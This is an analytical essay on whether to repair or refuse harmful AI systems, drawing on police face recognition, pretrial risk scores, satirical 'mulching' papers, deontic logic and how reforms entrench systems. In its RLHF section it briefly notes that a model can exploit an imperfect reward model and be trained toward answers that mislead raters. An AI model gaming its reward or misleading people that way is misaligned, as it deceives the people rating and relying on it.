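# Fixing a harmful AI system versus refusing to build it

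## The choice between repairing a system and refusing it

When an AI system does harm, its critics usually want either to repair it or to refuse it. Repairing a system means making it more accurate, fairer or safer without changing its purpose. Refusing it means declining to research, build, sell or use it, or forbidding others to. Critics of police face recognition and of the risk scores judges consult before trial have argued over this choice for years. AI safety researchers have a similar argument about the training methods companies use to control how chatbots behave.

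The dispute over face recognition is a clear example of this choice. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs failed most often on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft set out to repair its program by gathering more varied training photographs, and reported that June that error rates for darker-skinned people had fallen by a factor of up to 20. The writer Zoé Samudzi opposed such repairs in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*, asking why Black people would fight to become "more legible to a system designed to police us" and calling any help with the software's accuracy a pyrrhic victory at best.

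The programmer Nabil Hassein had reached the same position before the audit came out. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) sympathised with people trying to rid software of bias, but saw no reason to support technology that helps the state recognise and watch Black people. Hassein wrote as a police and prison abolitionist. Abolitionists aim to end a practice rather than improve it, and in disputes about AI that practice is usually the use of algorithms in policing, punishment and surveillance.

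Microsoft had repaired a gender classifier, but Samudzi and Hassein were worried about software that police use to identify people. Identification works differently from gender classification, and most of the argument depends on the difference.

### How face matching works

Face-matching software finds the face in an image, turns its features into a list of numbers, and compares that list with the lists for other photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is not the percentage chance that the match is right. Developers train the software on pairs of photographs so that it gives higher scores when both show the same person and lower scores when they don't. Whoever runs the system then picks a match threshold, the score above which it reports a possible match. Some live systems in British policing use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the UK's Parliamentary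 Office of Science and Technology.

A false positive is an incorrect match. A missed match, or false negative, is a failure to connect two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed matches, so any statement of a system's accuracy must name the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default threshold of 80% rather than the 99% its documentation recommended for police work. The ACLU replied that an unsafe default and little guidance make a product dangerous.

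The number of faces in the search matters as much as the threshold. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison (one-to-one matching), and after an error the owner usually just has to try again. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database (one-to-many matching), where a false positive, in the words of Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards agency, "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates that warrant further scrutiny." NIST tests one-to-one systems at a threshold that allows about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. If searching 100,000 stored faces amounts to 100,000 such comparisons, that threshold will produce three false matches on average, with about a 95% chance of at least one. Large searches therefore need far stricter thresholds. Alternatively, the software can list the closest faces for a person to choose among. The Federation of American Scientists points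 out that the software is often better at this task than people are and that its mistakes fall on the hard cases, so human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

Reported error rates also depend on the type of photograph and the denominator used. The best system in NIST's tests missed about one true match in 500 when comparing mugshots with other mugshots, but about one in 30 when comparing kiosk photographs with visa pictures. Surveillance footage is harder still. In London in 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts were correct. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which only makes sense as a share of every face scanned and is the relevant rate for a passer-by. About one in 200 alerts was false, which is the more relevant rate for someone officers have just stopped.

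Error rates differ by group because face recognition systems apply one threshold to everyone, while scores vary by group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that an algorithm may give systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, which can happen when the training photographs include too few people from the first group. This causes more false positives for that group, even when the photographs being compared are perfect. Missed matches have more to do with the photograph itself, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin. For the best system in March 2025, the false positive rate ranged from roughly one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to roughly one in 50 for West African women over 65.

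Some of that spread may be noise, since the most narrowly defined groups have the least data and mislabelled photographs can be counted as false matches. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5.

Repairing a facial recognition system might mean training it on more varied faces, using better cameras, raising the match threshold, or setting stricter rules for the officer who reads the results. More varied training data has to be collected from people. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has drawn attention to people who gave Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta five-dollar gift cards in return for face scans, and has asked whether researchers should gather any more data on people who are already heavily surveilled.

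### What a risk score is

A risk score sorts people by how often similar people did something in the past. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial, is simple enough to work out by hand. According to *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, a project that helps courts adopt the tool, it uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge, other pending charges, past convictions, past failures to appear in court and past sentences to jail or prison. Each fact carries points, which the software adds up separately for three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. It converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6 and the third into a yes-or-no "violence flag". Local officials agree beforehand on a table that links the scores to suggested release conditions, which the judge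 is free to ignore.

APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* traces the PSA's points to 1.5 million old case records from nearly 300 jurisdictions. The developers could use about half of the records. The rest were incomplete or involved people the court had kept in jail, so nobody could observe what those people would have done on release. The PSA also predicts arrest, which depends on both what people do and where police look.

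False positives are harder to define in pretrial risk assessment than in face matching. Of the people the PSA flagged for violence, police rearrested between 8.6 and 11 percent on a violent charge within six months of release, according to *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. One can count the other nine in ten as false positives, or read the flag as an estimate that the group has a raised rate of violent arrest, which may be accurate. Refitting the points on better data would make that rate more exact, but a judge would still have to decide whether a 10% chance of a violent arrest justifies keeping someone in jail.

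### How RLHF works, and the difference between capability and alignment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Its best-known early use on a general-purpose language model is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. The team hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

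1. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts (about 13,000 prompts went into this step), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a number that stands for how much people would like it.
3. The language model then answered another 31,000 or so prompts without any human ratings. The reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

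The reward model usually predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the rankings. The third step normally includes a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only an approximation and a language model can find answers that score well without being good. Training can also favour an answer that misleads people over one that is right, because the ratings record what people approve of. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) count this related weakness as fundamental to the method.

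RLHF is no longer the only training that follows word prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several stages, alongside training on problems whose answers a computer can check. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says all the leading labs still use RLHF.

Capability is what a system is able to do, while alignment, in the narrow sense used here, is whether it is trying to do what its operator wants. A system can have one without the other, as when a well-aligned assistant is ignorant or a very capable one pursues the wrong thing. In the InstructGPT work, the contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have known more, but it did more of what they asked. The RLHF models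 at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, a loss that the team called an "alignment tax" and then mostly removed.

In practice, repairing a system is hard to separate from improving it as a product, because a model that follows instructions is also more useful. Lambert credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success and with a "smaller bump in capabilities" on top of the change in style. When work meant to make AI safe also makes it more capable, the side effect is called a capability externality, and some AI safety researchers believe that RLHF's outweighed its benefit. Instruction-following is also dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and harmful ends, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow bad instructions better.

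### Forms of refusal

Refusal covers a range of acts. In rough order of reach, meaning how many people the decision binds, they are:

1. Not researching. A scientist leaves a problem alone, or declines to gather the data it needs. Colleagues can carry on.
2. Not building. An engineer or a company declines to turn known methods into a working system.
3. Not selling. A company has the system and keeps it from some or all buyers. Microsoft took this course in June 2020, when it halted sales of face recognition to US police until federal rules were in place.
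4. Withdrawing. A vendor or a user takes a working system out of service. IBM discontinued its face recognition system in the same month.
5. A moratorium, which is a pause with an end date or a condition for ending it. Amazon announced a one-year freeze on police use of Rekognition.
6. A legal ban, which binds people who disagree with it. Boston and San Francisco barred their police and other local agencies from using face recognition.

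The 2020 examples come from Najibi, then a doctoral student at Harvard, and they don't fit neatly into the list. Besides withdrawing its face recognition technology, IBM said it would stop researching and developing it, according to *Defund Facial Recognition*, an essay by a Black activist. Microsoft's refusal to sell was conditional, so it was also a moratorium. A ban can be narrow and temporary. US regulators forbade the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to use face recognition in its stores for five years, after bad matches had led staff to confront innocent customers.

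A non-reformist reform falls between repair and refusal. It reduces harm now and also shrinks the power or reach of the institution it changes. Deleting most of a police face database would qualify, but improving the accuracy of matches against the same database would not.

### Three questions that people run together

The main objection in Hassein's essay is that software able to identify Black people reliably would serve the police. The essay also suggests demanding that police stop using "such unreliable surveillance technologies". Better training data would answer the complaint about unreliability but strengthen the main objection. Arguments for refusal often contain this kind of conflict because they combine three questions that need separate answers.

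Some people object to a system's purpose and would reject it even if it worked perfectly. Samudzi and Hassein take this position on police identification. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for an end to secured money bail and for the release of most accused people "without the use of 'risk assessment' instruments". The Bail Project's *On Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools (Algorithms)* also opposes the tools, but repairs could in principle address some of its reasons, such as inaccurate and outdated data. In AI safety, some people think that nobody should build AI more capable than humans, however well its makers train it.

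Repairing a system can entrench it, making it last longer, spread further or become harder to remove. One route is legitimation, where the repair makes a practice look acceptable and so weakens opposition to it. Another is risk compensation, where people take more risks because a safeguard has made each act safer. Someone can approve of a system's purpose and still worry about entrenchment. The Federation of American Scientists, which favours many repairs, notes that more accurate face recognition may spread so widely that it makes more errors in total. Campaigners against pretrial scores ask whether a fairer score would make detention easier to defend, and the AI safety researchers who regret RLHF are mostly asking about entrenchment too.

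Whether refusing changes what happens depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person or firm refused. This question matters to companies under pressure to stop selling face recognition, and to campaigners deciding whether to press one vendor or seek a law. British police mainly use software from private suppliers such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, none of which was among the three American companies that stepped back from selling it in 2020. Court officials face the question when they decide how judges will make release decisions without a score, and AI safety researchers face it when they consider leaving a lab that would go on training models without them.

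## When the purpose itself is wrong

People who would reject a system even if it worked perfectly are making an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The thing the system does is wrong.
2. A more accurate or fairer version does more of it, or does it better.
3. So a repair doesn't answer the objection, and it may add to the wrong.

The conclusion makes two claims that need different support. Premise 1 is enough to show that making fewer mistakes doesn't solve a problem that mistakes didn't cause. The claim that a repair adds to the wrong also needs premise 2, which is empirical and can be true of some systems but not others.

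### A fair way to do something monstrous

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a spoof conference paper that provides a test case for this argument. An invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, grinds old people into a nutritious slurry and sells it as food. It has run short of volunteers, so it has automated the search. Software combs social media and phone data for people with few social ties, a vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company hires researchers to make the algorithm ethical, which the researchers take to mean fair, accountable and transparent.

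The researchers run the algorithm on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, who have consented through their employment contracts. They find that it is biased against white cisgender men. The engineers then gather more varied data, as Microsoft did for its gender classifier, by adding the photographs and social records of 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour.

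| Group | Tagged for mulching before the repair | After |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cisgender women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Native American trans women | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |
| Plain average of all 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |

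The gap between the most-tagged and least-tagged groups shrinks from about 44 percentage points to about 16, so the repair worked by the audit's standard. White cisgender men, whose treatment prompted the repair, gain nothing from it. Everybody else is worse off, and every non-white group now has a higher rate than white cisgender men. Parity limits only the differences between groups' rates, so a common rate of 50% satisfies it. A common rate of zero also satisfies it, and the company could have reached that by switching the machine off.

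The other repairs are similar. For accountability, the drone gives its target ten seconds to object. Relatives have thirty days to appeal, and the company then offers them a replacement old person at a discount. For transparency, a public website lets people upload their own photographs and see how the model would classify them, which also gives the company more data. Near the end, Keyes and colleagues have an imagined critic object that their method treats morality as a matter of implementation, when the problem is that "they're making people into sausage".

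The satire proves that a system can pass a fairness audit and still be an atrocity, but it proves less about real systems. Readers accept premise 1 without argument because nobody needs persuading that it is wrong to eat pensioners, whereas many people think police should be able to identify suspects. The satire also guarantees premise 2 by describing a repair that works by finding more victims. Retraining a police face matcher, by contrast, may mean that police stop fewer innocent people and catch more wanted people. Whether that increases harm overall depends on what police do with the correct matches.

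### The sequel about language models

Keyes and Hutson returned to the joke with three new co-authors in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026). The paper satirizes pluralistic alignment, which is research on getting language models to reflect the differing values of many communities instead of a single set. Its fictional product, ValueMulch, chooses its victims according to local values. Customers can pick a ready-made moral code, such as "Dignity-First Mulching", or upload their own.

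The paper reports results from 32 communities. It measures success by the gap between the rate at which the model selects members of a group and the rate the community says it wants. In the three communities tabulated, the gap never exceeds 0.04. For dissidents in one of them it is 0.00, a perfect score, which means the model kills dissidents at the rate that community says it wants.

The satire's sharpest point is in its methods section, where the model receives the number of people to mulch as an input and must return exactly that many names. A community's values can change who dies but not how many. Real pluralistic alignment needn't fix the number in advance, and a community could in principle vote for zero. But companies usually decide whether to deploy a model before they survey anyone about how it should behave, and the satire fairly criticizes that order.

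In a footnote, the authors set the satire aside and say they do not mean "that all alignment practices are evil". They claim only that if treating the design of values as a technical problem lets systems do harm, then perhaps treating it that way is not enough. A satire can support that modest claim. Whether actual alignment research has had this effect is a factual question, and a made-up company can't supply evidence on it.

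### Two accounts of what is wrong with face recognition

Real campaigners have to argue for premise 1, and they do so in different ways. Hassein's argument is based on who holds the technology. Hassein cites Georgetown University research which found half of American adults in at least one police face database, often because of a driving-licence photograph, and describes how Baltimore police used face recognition to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. If those matches were correct, the harm came from accurate recognition. On this view, which is the most convincing form of premise 2, a missed match protects someone, because being hard to recognise gives Black people what Hassein calls "some temporary advantages" against the state, and better training data would take those advantages away.

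Hassein supports the point about institutions with an analogy to Black police officers. They have proved as likely as white officers to commit brutality, Hassein writes, so there is no reason to expect more from software that includes Black faces. Hassein treats it as obvious that police will never use such technology to benefit Black people, and offers little to persuade a reader who doubts this. Hassein does not reject the technology outright, though, and ends the essay by calling for tools that communities build and control for their own benefit.

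In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, the computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026) argues that the wrong begins earlier, in the method. A typical modern system reduces about 2 million pixel values in the surveillance image to a list of 512 numbers that stands for a face. The list leaves out expression, setting and company, yet an institution then treats it as the authority on who somebody is. When Robert Williams told Detroit police that the man in their surveillance image was somebody else, an officer answered, "The computer says it's you." Da Hora calls this "computational epistemicide", after the philosopher Sueli Carneiro's work on how societies deny Black people's authority as knowers. Equal accuracy across groups would not fix these problems, so da Hora concludes that institutions should stop basing rights and access on face matching. People could instead hold credentials that they choose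 when to show, or have others in their community vouch for them.

Williams is an odd example for an argument about accurate systems, because the match was wrong. A better example is da Hora's report that 90.5% of the people police arrested in Brazil through face recognition between March and October 2019 were Black. A system that made no matching errors could have produced the same figure if police pointed the cameras mainly at Black neighbourhoods, or if most of the people on the watchlist were Black.

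It is difficult to blame the method, though, because a phone that unlocks by face recognition turns its owner's face into numbers in much the same way, and hardly anyone thinks it wrongs the owner. The paper partly concedes this, granting that a thermometer does no violence by measuring and that identifying people isn't wrong as such. On its account, the wrong comes when people can't choose the terms and have far more to lose than the institution does. The argument then depends mostly on who has power over whom, which brings it close to Hassein's. It also means the system might be repairable, since a police force could give people like Williams a real way to contest a match.

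### Systems that cannot do what their makers claim

Other critics argue that AI systems fail to do what they are built to do. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They deliberately leave aside calls to overhaul institutions such as the criminal justice system, because whoever deploys the tool can dismiss those calls as someone else's responsibility. They argue that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", by which they mean accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

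The researchers searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 such applications and chose eight for close study, including the criminal risk score COMPAS, a tool for screening families for child maltreatment, and software that scores job applicants. They checked each application for seven flaws and found all seven in every one, although the evidence is partial or indirect for more than half of the 56 pairings of flaw and application. They attribute the gaps in evidence to secretive developers and a lack of outside research.

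Some predictive tools have performed poorly. COMPAS had access to 137 features of each defendant, yet an experiment by Dressel and Farid found it no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a simple model using two features nearly matched it. The health technology company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, and claimed that it would rank a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't 76% to 83% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. A 2021 study measured 63%, and Epic later stopped selling that version.

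The sepsis tool had a good purpose, detecting sepsis early, but performed poorly, whereas Logan-Nolan's algorithm is effective at something terrible. Either poor performance or a wrong purpose can be grounds for refusal. Wang and colleagues want every system of this type treated as illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids the seven flaws. A developer could in principle meet that demand with evidence, but no accuracy figure would satisfy Hassein.

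### Would the objection survive zero error?

One way to separate these complaints is to imagine that the system never makes a mistake about anybody and ask whether the objection still stands. If it does, the objection is to the purpose, or at least to something other than mistakes. If it doesn't, repair is the right kind of answer, even if nobody can carry it out.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly asks whether it would be just to jail people before trial based on their COMPAS risk scores if the scores showed no racial disparity. The news organisation ProPublica made COMPAS notorious in 2016 by showing that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Legal scholars were debating whether it is legitimate to detain people for what they might do, a form of "precrime", long before anyone audited an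 algorithm. Narayanan doesn't take a side in that debate, and complains only that attention to racial disparity has crowded it out. Zero error is a stricter supposition than zero disparity, because a score can be wrong equally often for every group.

The test requires a definition of error. Pretrial scores predict arrests, not crimes, so anyone applying the test to such a score should specify whether they are imagining perfect knowledge of arrests or of crimes. Some objections would still hold if the score predicted every arrest correctly, but not if it predicted every crime correctly.

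Under this test, three of the seven flaws disappear with the errors: the limits on predicting people's lives, the mismatch between training data and the place of use, and unequal error rates between groups. The gap between prediction and decision remains. In one of the paper's examples, a student may be certain to drop out because they are moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that. Similarly, a perfect forecast of who will miss a court date doesn't show that jail is a better response than helping them attend. So even critics who set out to judge these systems by their makers' own standards end up with an objection that perfect accuracy wouldn't resolve.

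Sorting objections this way doesn't settle what to do. Someone who would welcome a perfect pretrial score may still refuse every existing one, because they all make errors and those errors put people in jail.

### Saying "don't build it" and "if you build it, make it fair"

Campaigners often want both to ask for a fair version of a system and to object to its purpose. The worry is that anyone who asks for a fair version has accepted that the system will be built, and so has given up the objection.

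The duty to build fairly a system that shouldn't be built is what philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only if somebody breaks another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives some everyday cases: you shouldn't hurt your friend, but if you have, you should apologise. Demanding an apology doesn't mean endorsing the injury.

This proved hard to express in formal logic. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences about a man called Jones. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. The four sentences seem consistent, but the standard logic of obligation derives a contradiction from them. The same problem arises for a company that ought not to build a face recognition system.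 O stands for "it ought to be that", b for "the company builds the system" and s for "the company collects face scans from a wide range of people".

1. O(not b): the company ought not to build it.
2. O(if not b, then not s): it ought to be that if the company doesn't build it, it collects no scans.
3. If b, then O(s): if the company does build it, it ought to collect scans from a wide range of people.
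4. b: the company builds it.

Lines 1 and 2 yield O(not s), and lines 3 and 4 yield O(s). The system, called standard deontic logic, doesn't allow an act to be both obligatory and forbidden. Since the sentences are plainly compatible, most logicians have concluded that the translation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes near-universal agreement that the standard system can't express the third sentence properly.

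James Forrester's gentle murder paradox of 1984 comes closer to the campaigners' problem. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the derivation, which in outline goes:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently (from 2 and 3).
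5. Anyone who murders gently murders.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones (from 4 and 5, by the rule that whatever follows from an obligatory act is itself obligatory).

Campaigners face the same argument with "build" in place of "murder" and "fairly" in place of "gently". They are accused of asking for the system to be built, because they asked the company to build it fairly, and building it fairly involves building it.

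The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two steps in the argument that can be rejected. The first is the rule behind line 6. A nurse ought to dress a patient's wound, and dressing a wound requires that there be one, but it doesn't follow that the patient ought to be wounded. The second is the step to line 4. On this objection, "if Smith murders Jones" means "given that Smith murders Jones", and the duty remains conditional on the murder even if Smith does murder Jones.

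*Introduction*, by McNamara and Prakken, explains how to make this reading precise by ranking the possible outcomes from best to worst. "It ought to be that A, given B" is true when A holds in all the best outcomes in which B holds. A campaigner might rank "never built" first, "built and fair" second and "built and unfair" third. On this ranking, the company ought not to build the system, because the best outcome is the one without it. Given that the company builds the system, it ought to make it fair, because the fair outcome is the best one remaining. Both demands are true on the same ranking, so they are consistent. "The company ought to build it" is false on that ranking, so the campaigner can ask for the repair without conceding that the purpose is acceptable.

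Joaquin reports that logicians still disagree about how best to treat Forrester's puzzle, and proposes that obligations attach to commands and not to descriptions of what people do. But the disagreement is about which step of the derivation to give up, and hardly anyone resolves the puzzle by deciding that "don't murder" and "if you must, be gentle" contradict each other.

Showing that the two demands are compatible doesn't show that the demand for fairness is right. In the mulching case, it is sensible to rank "built and unfair", with an average rate of 9%, above "built and fair", with an average of almost 50%. So if the company runs the machine, it ought not to make that repair. Conditional duties can also lapse when we learn more. In an example from McNamara and Prakken, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if I also know that there is poison in it. Similarly, a campaigner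 who says "if you build it, make it accurate" may have to withdraw the advice on learning that the police will use the extra accuracy to identify protesters. These points all depend on premise 2.

The campaigner's audience also matters. Smith can't choose whether to kill Jones once Jones is dead, but a police force that runs face recognition can switch it off on any day, so its duty to stop is never replaced by a duty only to be careful. A defence lawyer whose client has already been matched can't switch the system off, and may have only its error rate to argue about. Logic can't determine how an audience will interpret a demand to stop using the system when it is made alongside a demand to make it fairer. A campaign for a fairer system may entrench it even though the campaigners haven't conceded that it should be used.

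### Mixed purposes, present errors and the human alternative

Defenders of repair can argue, first, that hardly any real system has only one use, as the mulching machine does. Police also use face recognition to find missing children and people suspected of violent crimes. da Hora accepts that these cases are real, but replies that they are exceptional, while the infrastructure they justify is permanent and is used on whole populations who are neither missing nor suspected. This reply is strong against cameras that scan every passer-by. It has less force against a single search after a murder, although that search also needs a database, usually full of people who have done nothing. Premise 1 should therefore name a use rather than a technology, so that refusal can be limited to that use. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish among predictive systems, asking for much more justification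 when the state runs the system, when people can't go elsewhere, and when it imposes burdens such as detention. An agency that uses machine learning to decide who sees holiday adverts needs little justification.

Errors also hurt people now, whatever happens to the institution later. Detroit police held Williams for thirty hours. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her on another false match and held her for eleven hours. It would be callous to tell either of them that accuracy doesn't matter. But a ban would also have spared them, so their cases favour repair over refusal only where refusal isn't available or would take much longer. There, the conditional duty applies, and someone who wants the system gone can consistently press for a higher match threshold in the meantime.

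The hardest argument for opponents of risk scores to answer is that human decisions without them may be worse. Judges who decide without a score can be biased and inconsistent, and they don't have to state their aims. Wang and colleagues account for this in their standard, under which a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either shares the flaws or causes other serious harm. One alternative they list is a simple formula that an official can work out by hand, which often predicts about as well as machine learning and is far easier to challenge. Another is a lottery among qualified applicants, which suits college places and research grants, but they doubt that it suits bail, where equal treatment matters more.

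An abolitionist can answer that humans already doing something wrong is no reason to automate it. The imagined critic in Keyes and colleagues' paper opposes every machine for mashing grandmothers, "whether it is driven by an algorithm or a human". If jailing people for crimes they haven't committed is wrong, it is also wrong when a judge does it without an algorithm. But ending pretrial detention could take decades, and judges will keep deciding cases in the meantime, with or without a risk score. Someone who wants the score withdrawn tomorrow therefore needs to know whether judges jail fewer people without it.

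## How a repair can entrench a system

The claim that a repair entrenched a system is about cause and effect, and it can be false even when the system's purpose is plainly wrong. It is also hard to check, because nobody can see what would have happened without the repair. British police have kept using face recognition since tests found bias in it, but they might have done so whether or not anyone tried to fix the bias.

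Critics have suggested at least five ways a repair could entrench a system, not counting risk compensation. They often appear together as a single warning, but they lead to different predictions, and a particular repair might trigger only one of them.

### Making the practice look acceptable

Legitimation works by improving people's opinion of the practice. Some of the most detailed allegations of this come from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that wants to abolish police surveillance in Los Angeles. From 2011 to 2019 the city's police ran a scheme called LASER, which used data-mining software to score people on how likely they were to commit crimes. The group's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* reports that a fifth of the people the scheme labelled "chronic offenders" had no previous arrests or police contact. When residents protested, the police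 pointed to an endorsement from the Vera Institute, a reform non-profit.

The police ended LASER in April 2019 and stopped using PredPol, another predictive policing product, a year later. The same month, they announced "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing", which promised efficiency and accountability. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". According to Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform*, the data and the resulting policing stayed the same, while the new language made the systems "more difficult to dismantle".

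If the Coalition is right, no repair took place. Legitimation only requires people to believe in a repair, so a fake one may legitimize a system as well as a real one would, without any of the benefits. But the episode is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. Vera's endorsement didn't save LASER, and a new slogan is only evidence of what a company hopes the public will think.

A better test would compare people who have heard about a repair with similar people who haven't. If the repair legitimizes the system, those who have heard about it should become more accepting even of things it didn't change. Someone who learns that face recognition now errs equally often for every group might worry less about police scanning a protest, although equal error rates have no bearing on that. If the repair doesn't legitimize the system, only people who objected to the errors should change their minds,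 and they will have a good reason to.

### Losing the best argument

The Tenth Amendment Center, a libertarian-right group that opposes federal surveillance, wants limits or bans on face recognition but warns campaigners against relying on the software's mistakes to make their case. It accepts that the mistakes are troubling, and cites a test in which the software wrongly matched 26 California legislators to arrest photographs. But it asks, "how do we fight its proliferation once it improves?"

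Repairing a system can entrench it even if nobody's opinion of surveillance improves. On a nine-member city council, for example, three members might oppose police face recognition on privacy grounds, three might oppose it only because it misidentifies people, and three might support it. A ban would pass six to three. If the vendor fixed the errors before the vote, the second group would no longer object, and the ban would fail six to three.

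If repairing a system helps entrench it, bans should become harder to pass as error rates fall, and politicians who stop supporting bans should cite better accuracy as their reason. If it doesn't, opponents of the system will turn to privacy or some other argument and win about as often as before.

The warning is about what campaigners should say, not whether the software should be repaired. Vendors have commercial reasons to improve accuracy whatever campaigners argue. Following the advice also has a drawback, because the three members of the imaginary council who care only about errors are the ones who could pass a ban today. Once in force, a ban may survive later improvements to the software, since somebody would have to organise a repeal.

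### Collecting more faces

In their December 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Powles and Nissenbaum argue that adding more women of colour to a face recognition system's training data helps designers perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification" and makes people, especially minorities, "more machine readable". Unlike the first two routes to entrenchment, this one doesn't depend on anyone's opinions or votes.

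Developers train the software on one set of photographs, and police search another. Giving a face scan to a developer doesn't make a woman findable, since a search can return only faces in the police database. But the retrained software may be better at recognising everyone in her group, which would also expose people who never gave a scan but whose mugshots or driving-licence photographs the police already hold.

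If such a repair entrenches the system, police will probably make more correct matches in the group, then run more searches and make more arrests there. The database would also grow if the developer let police search the training photographs. If the repair doesn't entrench the system this way, wrongful matches will fall while searches and arrests stay about the same. Some repairs can't have this effect. Raising the match threshold, for example, requires no new faces and produces fewer matches.

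### Money and dependence

Repairs cost money and need people to run them. The prison abolition group Critical Resistance (2022) objects to body cameras partly because they require larger police budgets. It also objects to civilian oversight boards, which would have no work without police, partly because some "become structurally invested in their existence".

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition points to the Policing Project, a non-profit that helped write the Los Angeles police's body-camera policies and receives funding from the camera maker Axon. Once the policies were in place, the police paid Axon more than $36 million for cameras and for storing and analysing the footage. The Coalition also says that police included one reformer's proposals for regulating surveillance in a request for an extra $213 million. These figures show that reform can be expensive, but not that it kept any system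 in use. The $213 million was only a request, and a police force that wanted body cameras would have bought them from someone under any policy.

An agency can end up keeping an expensive system because of what it has already spent or because it has come to depend on the system. Past spending is no reason to continue, since the agency can't get the money back, but officials who defended the purchase may not want to admit that it was a waste. Dependence is a better reason, because going back is expensive if the agency has dismissed the staff who used to do the job by hand.

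On either account, systems that received costly repairs should outlast equally good systems that didn't. Simply comparing how long the two groups last would exaggerate the effect, because agencies are more likely to pay for repairs to systems they already intend to keep. There are also counterexamples. Microsoft, for example, repaired its gender classifier in 2018 but still halted sales of face recognition to US police two years later.

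### Where reformers spend their effort

Powles and Nissenbaum think the most dangerous effect of work on bias is to distract people from asking, "Should we be building these systems at all?" Companies that present AI as inevitable can admit to bias as "a strategic concession", as they do with job losses, and then count each gain in fairness as a victory. The sociologist Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, adds that blaming biased data can protect AI from criticism by placing the fault outside the technology.

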